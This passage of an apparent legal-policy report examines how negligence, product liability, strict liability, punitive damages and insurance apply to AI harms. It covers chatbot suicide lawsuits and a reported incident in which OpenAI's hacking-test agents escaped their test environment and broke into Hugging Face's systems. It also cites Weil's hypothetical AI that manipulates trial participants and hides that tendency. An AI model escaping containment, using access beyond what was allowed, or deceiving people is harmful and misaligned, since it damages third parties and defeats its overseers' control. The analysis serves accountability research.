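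California could reduce that uncertainty by adding approved outside investigators to the list of people employees may report to. It could limit the protection to information relevant to the incident and require the investigators to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then answer an investigator's questions without having to guess whether the company would call their answers a breach of trust.

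## Compensation when the developer was careless or the product defective

If the developer will not voluntarily pay for the damage caused by a breach, the injured party has to sue. Most claims rely on negligence, which requires proof that the developer was careless, or on product liability, which requires proof that its product was defective. Families suing over chatbots usually rely on both. A company damaged by another developer's test will mostly have to rely on negligence.

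### The parts of a negligence claim

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) favours negligence because it makes courts examine the people who build and test AI systems, not just the technology. A claimant must prove each of five things on the balance of probabilities: the developer owed the claimant a duty of care, the developer breached that duty, the harm would not have happened without the breach (factual cause), the harm was not too remote from the breach (proximate cause), and the claimant suffered a kind of injury that the law compensates.

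The duty of care is usually easy to establish, because American courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. The duty is harder to establish when a third person does the harm, since a company generally has no duty to prevent a stranger's crime. OpenAI makes this argument in a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument would not work against a claim by Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

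Most disputes will be about whether the developer breached its duty of care. Courts ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Choi expects such a developer to know the field's common techniques but not to adopt research that few people have put into practice. Following industry standards helps a developer's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. An employer is also liable when its employees are careless at work, so Hugging Face would not have to find out which of OpenAI's managers approved the restart on 7 July.

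Choi suggests that the negligence standard for doctors might suit AI better. A doctor who follows an established practice in the profession, even a minority one, is usually not negligent. This standard would let developers try different methods while the field is young, but it seems too lenient for dangerous tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off filters and relied heavily on the test environment, so each could have cited the other's conduct as evidence of custom. Choi's version would still treat obviously unacceptable practices as negligent, which might include OpenAI's restart of its tests.

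To prove factual cause, a claimant must show that better precautions would have prevented the harm. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence, because OpenAI itself estimated that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the agents broke in. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but many admit a company's own analysis of what went wrong.

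The proximate cause requirement rules out compensation for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Choi thinks a developer has a fairly strong defence if a third party retrained its model and changed how it behaves. The defence is weaker if a user tricked the model, since courts have sometimes considered hijacking foreseeable. Choi is least persuaded by the claim that the AI system itself broke the chain of causation, because the developer only had to foresee the general kind of harm.

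### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, who had also written the *T. J. Hooper* opinion about tugboats without radios, proposed a way to decide how much care is enough. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

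B < P × L.

Suppose that properly isolating a test environment costs $5 million, and that without isolation there is a 2% chance of a breach that would cause $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, twice the cost of isolation, so a developer that doesn't isolate the environment is careless.

This calculation assumes that isolation removes the whole risk. If it only reduced the chance of a breach from 2% to 1.2%, it would prevent an expected loss of $4 million, and a developer could reasonably decide not to spend $5 million on it. Courts should therefore compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which may be much less than the total expected harm.

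The formula shows why warnings matter, although the probabilities are guesses and juries seldom do the calculation. In the first example, isolation is worth paying for whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 1%. Before May 2026, OpenAI might have argued that the chance was lower. By 7 July, its agents had reached the internet and taken over Artifactory, and the burden of waiting a few more days was small. Under the formula, the restart looks more careless than the original design of the test.

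### Whether the test should have happened

In negligence cases, courts mostly examine the precautions someone took, not whether the activity itself was justified. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

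The example of the test can be extended to show the same gap. Suppose isolation cuts the chance of a breach from 2% to 0.5%. This prevents an expected loss of $7.5 million, so reasonable care requires the developer to spend the $5 million it costs. An expected loss of $2.5 million remains. If the developer would gain only $1 million from the test after all its costs, the test does more harm than good on average. But the developer has taken reasonable care and is not liable for a breach, so it still gains $1 million by running the test.

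Weil thinks this also protects developers that release models too early. A company that carries out the usual safety training and tests is unlikely to be liable if a criminal jailbreaks the model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. The usual precautions may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. Weil proposes liability without proof of fault.

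His criticism is right about careful developers running dangerous tests, but it applies less to the breaches of 2026. A court can treat a decision to continue as careless when the developer had a safer option, such as delaying a restart or first checking for an internet connection. A claimant would not need to persuade the court that nobody should test hacking ability.

### Defects, and whether a chatbot is a product

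American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, which seldom matters for software because every copy is the same. A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe. Courts test for it by asking whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The third kind is a failure to warn users of a risk.

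Courts now judge most product claims by standards of reasonableness that resemble negligence, as Choi points out, even though the maker's carelessness is irrelevant in theory. Comparing a design with a safer alternative is close to applying Hand's formula to the product.

The alternative-design test is awkward to apply to language models. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that a developer often cannot link a particular answer to any particular piece of programming. This is a greater difficulty for a claimant who objects to a single sentence than for one who objects to a feature, because an expert can compare a chatbot that ends conversations about self-harm with one that continues them without knowing how either produced its words.

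The harder question is whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability does not cover services, and courts have traditionally hesitated to apply it to software. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated lawsuits against it.

The most important decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge considered the app a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the decision as part of a possible shift in how courts treat software.

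Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. National Law Review says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The second reading is safer, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind may give claimants false hope.

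In the California social media case against Meta and YouTube, by contrast, the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms' features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes. The claimant still won in March 2026, when the jury found the companies negligent. The verdict suggests that families who can prove carelessness can win against technology companies without settling whether the technology is a product.

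Google is using the distinction between design and expression to defend its Gemini chatbot in another case about a user's suicide. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the complaint's design claims are really objections to what the chatbot wrote. The line is hard to draw, since a chatbot's design affects people mainly through its words. Still, design choices such as storing a user's confidences in memory or omitting a cut-off are separate from any one message, and a court can judge them without deciding which ideas are acceptable.

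### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

According to the parents, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. At first it encouraged him to think positively, but later it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. The parents say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages, but that the company did nothing. They also accuse OpenAI of removing a safeguard that automatically ended such conversations and of shortening its safety testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

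The Raines are suing OpenAI for both product liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their design claim relies on the consumer test. They allege that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The alleged flags matter more to the negligence claim. If OpenAI's system detected the danger and nobody acted, the company failed in its oversight and would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

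*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and argues that his misuse of ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI says that its terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, that Adam got around the warnings by pretending to be developing a character, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had found information about suicide elsewhere.

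The misuse argument seems weak. A maker must allow for foreseeable misuse, and pretending that a request is fiction is one of the best-known ways around a chatbot's limits. A teenager in distress is also unlikely to be thinking about terms of use. The causation argument is stronger. American courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions, and the Raines will have to show that a safer design would probably have changed the outcome. The complete conversations should help a jury decide. OpenAI (2025) says it gave the court the transcripts under seal and that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

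The case is still far from a verdict. In February 2026 a judge combined it with 11 others for joint management (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Their case was the oldest, so they probably had the most to lose from the pause while the court system assigned a judge. The families who asked for coordination object to ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users, and say that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks.

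*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen lawsuits by late July. The claimants' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years. No reported ruling has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective.

A federal judge in California has let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar case in the state courts, in what Courthouse News reports was a procedural ruling. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five new private complaints in one week of October, as well as eight from state attorneys general.

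### Models that were never released

Even if courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, that decision may not help the victims of a model that its developer never released, because American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian would normally sue over how the company ran the test, because the company had not yet sold the car.

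OpenAI's internal research model, which was behind most of the July attack, is in the same position as the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but OpenAI had removed the filters that customers' versions have, so the company could argue that the tested version was never a product either. A court might stretch the definition of a product, but Hugging Face would have little reason to depend on that, because negligence covers how a test is conducted whether or not the model ever goes on sale.

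### The revised EU directive

EU product liability law is about to change in favour of claimants. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unless a later update substantially modifies them, older products remain under a 1985 directive that fits most software badly.

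A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally.

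The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. Suppose a chatbot released in 2027 encourages a Belgian teenager to harm herself. Once her parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, such as alerts from its monitors, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the developer refuses, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

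Even if the parents receive the records, they may be unable to explain a neural network. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. These rules resemble the narrower alternative to Singhal's reversed burden of proof.

Developers can still defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although a country may choose not to allow this defence. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A developer may also try an argument similar to Google's. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice, since the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on.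 A chatbot is different because it is designed to produce the advice, but European courts have not yet decided the point.

The directive does little about unreleased models, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. The directive might therefore cover a European company that used a model for its own business, but it would almost certainly not cover a test on OpenAI's American computers.

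### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it.

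The breaches of 2026 have revived the idea. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the current rules, about the case for a new approach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act can deal with autonomous agents. But even if the Act helps prevent breaches, it does not itself give an injured business a right to claim damages.

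Reviving the old text would not be enough. Victims could have used its disclosure rule only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model undergoing an internal test would probably not have counted as one. A replacement should cover testing and let companies obtain records after showing some evidence of an intrusion. Without a replacement, compensation depends on national law. French courts, for example, award it for purely financial losses more readily than German courts do.

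### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI was careless. Its main difficulty would be showing an injury that negligence law compensates. American courts readily award damages for physical injury, damaged property and the financial losses that follow from them. They often reject claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits or goodwill, because one accident can affect the finances of a great many people. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, for instance, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when residents moved away.

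That reasoning applies less well to Hugging Face, which was the direct target of the attack. A minority of courts allow claims for economic loss if there is a clear way to limit them, and Choi notes that data breach cases have become an exception to the usual rule. That exception may help the customers whose datasets the agents accessed more than it helps Hugging Face, since these cases typically concern people whose data was exposed. Hugging Face would do better to start with the altered code repository and the server the agents fully controlled, though courts disagree on whether digital records count as property in this sense.

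The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring their systems. But it requires intentional or knowing misconduct, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The Act also bars claims for the negligent design of software.

| Loss | Negligence | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if Hugging Face could prove intent |
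|---|---|---|
| Restoring altered code and servers | Possible, if the court sees damage to property | Recoverable |
| Investigating the attack and replacing credentials | Uncertain, unless the cost follows from property damage | Recoverable |
| Income lost while a service was down | Usually barred without property damage | Recoverable |
| Damage to reputation | Usually barred without property damage | Doubtful |
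| Computing power for future defences | Not compensation for a past loss | Not recoverable |

Hugging Face could not claim under the revised European directive even for a later attack, because only individuals can. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so if their agreement prohibited unauthorised access, Hugging Face could sue for breach of contract without having to show property damage. The agreement might also limit what either side can recover.

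OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, since the agents used working credentials from a public dataset and exploited weaknesses in its servers. In California, if this argument succeeded, it would reduce the damages in a negligence claim but not defeat the claim. If a jury found $10 million of recoverable losses and considered Hugging Face 20% responsible, OpenAI would owe $8 million.

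## Compensation without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance

A victim of an escaped agent can lose a negligence case even when everyone agrees whose agent did the damage, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether or not it was careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for applying this rule to AI after the breaches of 2026. Some supporters would also require developers to buy insurance, because a developer found liable may be unable to pay.

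### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule grew out of an 1868 English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the modern American test requires that the activity be uncommon and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions. Driving is also dangerous, but it is so common that courts apply negligence law to accidents instead.

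Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, applies the test to models' hacking ability. By developers' own account, models are rapidly getting better at exploiting software weaknesses, and the safeguards on such complex systems are bound to be imperfect. Even a careful developer therefore puts other people's computers at risk, much as a careful blaster cannot control where every rock lands. Porcaro suggests that a victim might recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the user running it. Judges and juries would not have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

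Weil would apply the rule to a broader danger, the creation of powerful AI systems that their makers do not understand. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, similarly relies on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

### Deciding whether to run a test

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it makes a developer consider whether a risky activity is worth doing at all. Negligence law, which uses the Hand formula to assess precautions, mostly doesn't address that question.

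In the earlier example, a well-isolated test earned the developer $1 million but left outsiders with an expected loss of $2.5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count that loss as its own. It would then lose $1.5 million on average by running the test, and would do better to cancel it or find a safer way to learn the same thing.

The developer would still pay for isolation, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. Strict liability therefore keeps the incentive to take precautions and adds an incentive to avoid tests whose remaining risk outweighs their benefit.

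### Whether the doctrine fits AI

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). His prediction seems right for most cases, because a developer could contest each part of the test.

A developer could argue that AI is in common use because vast numbers of people talk to chatbots. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how the court defines the activity. Few organisations train frontier models, and hardly any launch tens of thousands of hacking agents with the filters switched off. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the particular test was abnormally dangerous than that AI as a whole is.

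Porcaro acknowledges that the requirement of physical harm is a bigger difficulty. Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or property damage, but many safeguard breaches cause financial loss or expose data. Porcaro thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. The case for extending it would be stronger for an agent that disabled a hospital's equipment than for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

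A claimant must also show that reasonable care would not have removed the danger. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could argue something similar about the July attack, since it estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm before the agents broke in. Any evidence from Hugging Face that OpenAI was careless could also weaken its case for strict liability, by suggesting that ordinary care would have prevented the attack.

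Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that a particular developer's system caused the damage, and the best evidence is usually in that developer's logs. The harm must also come from the danger that justified strict liability. In a 1954 case in Washington State, vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for frightening mink. For the same reason, a court that considered an AI model abnormally dangerous because it could hack would probably not apply strict liability to harm from its bad tax advice.

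A legislature could settle some of these arguments in advance. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence. It also objects to contracts that pass liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model.

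That reasoning supports strict liability for harm of any size, but the bill applies it only to catastrophic harm. Hugging Face would probably still have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The bill would therefore matter most for losses that the developer may be unable to pay for.

### Losses larger than the company

Suppose that a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $50 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. A safety measure that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the developer only $25 million, so a company that cared only about its finances would not buy it.

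Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it changes when the company has to pay but does not give it more money. Weil adds that a large enough disaster could leave no functioning court to hear the claims.

Kahn cites a report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the backlash from a very large incident, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down financial services, internet access, power or water. Such an attack could cost far less than $1 trillion and still exceed what a smaller developer could pay.

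### Punitive damages for warning shots

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for the expected cost of such a disaster when a smaller, related accident reveals the risk and gives courts a case they can handle. They would pay through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

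Weil gives the example of an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to finish a task, and a more capable system with the same tendency might hide that tendency until it could do far more harm. Weil would make the company responsible pay for that risk too.

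In the example above, $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm is missing from the developer's calculations. Suppose that a smaller accident revealing the same danger has a 10% chance of happening each year. For the expected payment to reach $950 million, the developer would have to pay $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each such accident. A company with $50 billion could afford that. The remedy stops working as these accidents become rarer:

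| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed each time | Could a company with $50 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| 1.9% | $50 billion | Only by giving up everything it owns |
| 1% | $95 billion | No |

Weil recognises this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten warning shots the limit falls to ten times that loss. If warning shots turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring AI systems to get government approval, as medicines do.

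The safety incidents of 2026 suggest that warnings may be fairly common, but nobody knows whether a catastrophe would come from the same weakness. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that developers might work hard to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the larger danger. For example, a company could train its agents to avoid one detectable kind of break-in without correcting the underlying tendency. Weil proposes higher damages where preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, but a jury would find that connection very hard to measure.

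The size of the award would also depend on a guess about the chance of the $1 trillion loss, and experts could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the same calculation would give damages of $950 million per accident instead of $9.5 billion.

### Whether courts would allow it

American courts would almost certainly reject a $9.5 billion award of this kind under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an accident caused $10 million of damage, that guideline would allow a punitive award of about $90 million. With a 10% yearly chance of such an accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by $9 million, less than 1% of the missing $950 million.

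Courts have occasionally allowed much higher ratios. In 1993, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more if it had succeeded. That decision helps Weil because it lets courts consider harm that did not happen. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. They may consider the danger to others only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Almost all of the $9.5 billion would represent danger to people outside the lawsuit.

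State law is another obstacle. In California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, a director, officer or senior manager must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. Hugging Face would therefore have to find out who at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board, which would make it hard to prove that they consciously ignored the danger.

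A state legislature could allow punitive damages without proof of malice, but the constitutional limits on those damages would still apply. It might do better to charge developers for catastrophic risk before an accident, through a tax or an insurance requirement, which would not be subject to those limits but would still require someone to estimate the risk.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A developer can run out of money long before it causes a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

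The company blamed its high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Running costs appear to have mattered most, based on the published figures. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

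The bankruptcy could still leave an injured family unpaid, though nothing made public so far shows that it has. Character.AI had agreed earlier in the year to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google, which had rehired the app's founders, was also part of the agreement in principle. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much each owed or whether the families were paid before October. Google could easily pay a share of the settlements even if Character.AI could not.

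Families without a settlement are in a weaker position. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a new injury lawsuit against the company in August, two months before the bankruptcy filing. A bankruptcy normally pauses such lawsuits, and injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

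The sale of the business may not raise much for them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own notice, values the winning bid for the app at over $32 million. Disney has bid a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would lose over $20 million between its bankruptcy filing and 31 December, when the sale is due to be completed.

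The families probably cannot pursue the buyer either. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. The app could therefore continue under a new owner while the claims remained with the old company. A judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Compulsory liability insurance could have given these families another source of payment, because an insurer generally still has to pay covered claims after its customer goes bankrupt. Neither the state laws on frontier models nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to buy it.

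### Insurance as a regulator

Insurance can also change how a developer behaves before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law made the developer with $50 billion in assets buy a further $100 billion of cover against the 0.1% yearly risk. To avoid losing money on average, the insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year. The developer would face $150 million a year in premiums and expected liability instead of $50 million. If a safeguard halved the risk and the insurer could verify it, the premium could fall by $50 million.

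*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes other methods insurers use. They leave the customer to pay part of each loss, make cover conditional on safety practices, monitor the customer's conduct and refuse claims when the customer breaks the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. An insurer covering an AI developer might insist on inspecting its test environments, or exclude any test that staff ran without a live monitor. Such an exclusion would have given OpenAI a direct financial reason to extend its monitors to its hacking tests.

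These methods do not always work. Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same premium, so neither can lower its premium by improving. Trout also cites insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to complete checklists and hide information. An insurer worried about lawsuits might advise a developer not to write down what its staff noticed, which would make later investigations harder.

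An exclusion can also leave a victim unpaid, because the insurer may refuse to pay if the developer has broken a condition of its policy. A compulsory scheme should therefore make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer.

### What insurers now exclude

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks instead of trying to control them. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to other people. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from any use or development of AI. It applies to certain other policies, including those that protect company directors.

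These exclusions are not universal, and specialist insurers now sell policies for AI failures, but a company can no longer assume that its ordinary policy covers its AI systems. The exclusions are understandable, because insurers set prices from past losses and have few AI losses to study. Insurers also fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once, whereas a house fire usually stays within one street.

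Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance could still reduce the risk from frontier models, but only if governments intervene. He expects it to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm strangers, because companies already have a reason to avoid injuring their customers, who may take their business elsewhere even if nobody sues. Developers also have reason to neglect safety because they are competing for market share and their rivals can benefit from any safety research they pay for, and founders may be overconfident.

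Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would do so through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not insure itself through a company that it alone owned. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would work less well.

A single insurer would be useful even without a catastrophe, because it could see incidents at every member company and warn the others, which no reporting system now does. But the members would be competitors with secrets to protect, and they might all have the same weakness, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their test environments. If the members owned the insurer, they might also agree on standards that suited them all.

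Trout's requirement would do little for the families suing Character.AI because it concentrates on catastrophes. They would need something more like compulsory car insurance, with moderate cover for ordinary injuries. The two requirements could coexist, since insurance of that kind would mainly compensate victims, while Trout's requirement is mainly meant to prevent disasters.

### The nuclear model

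The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not offer enough cover for nuclear power stations. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides compensation in two layers. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge, in yearly instalments of less than $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors taking part, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

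An accident costing $5 billion would therefore use up the $500 million policy, and the operators would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. Nobody in the industry has to pay for damage above the limit. Congress has promised to consider what further action is needed, but victims have no guarantee of full compensation.

The same funds cover suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to work out which company made the mistake before they can be paid. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up many of their legal defences, including the argument that they were not careless. Officials decided that this rule did not apply to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but insurers still began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

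Because operators share the cost of one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, they set up an industry body that inspects plants, and its ratings affect what operators pay for property insurance. The operators also knew that another serious accident could turn the public against all of them, so the shared payments were not their only reason to monitor one another.

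To match the $16 billion nuclear fund, five AI developers would each have to promise over $3 billion. The largest could probably pay that in instalments, and each developer would have a reason to ask how its rivals ran their tests. But a fund of that size would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

Weil opposes copying the liability limit. He argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent catastrophes, because developers who know about the cap can ignore any losses above it. He also points out that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

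Lawmakers could keep the shared fund but remove the cap, so that the developer responsible still owed whatever the fund did not cover. Japan makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault and without a limit. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay the claims itself, and the government had to provide funds and take control of the company.

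## Fines, court orders and penalties for individual managers

Public authorities can act against a company even if no victim is willing to sue for compensation, and they can seek a fine or an order that changes how the company runs its tests. The most important case of this kind began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

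### California's two legal theories

California has a law written for frontier models, SB 53, but the title of its complaint cites two older, more general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The choice is understandable, since SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, misleading the public, or failing to publish or report required information, but not for a break-in as such. It probably did not require OpenAI to report this one.

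The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that OpenAI's statements were fraudulent, the state has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

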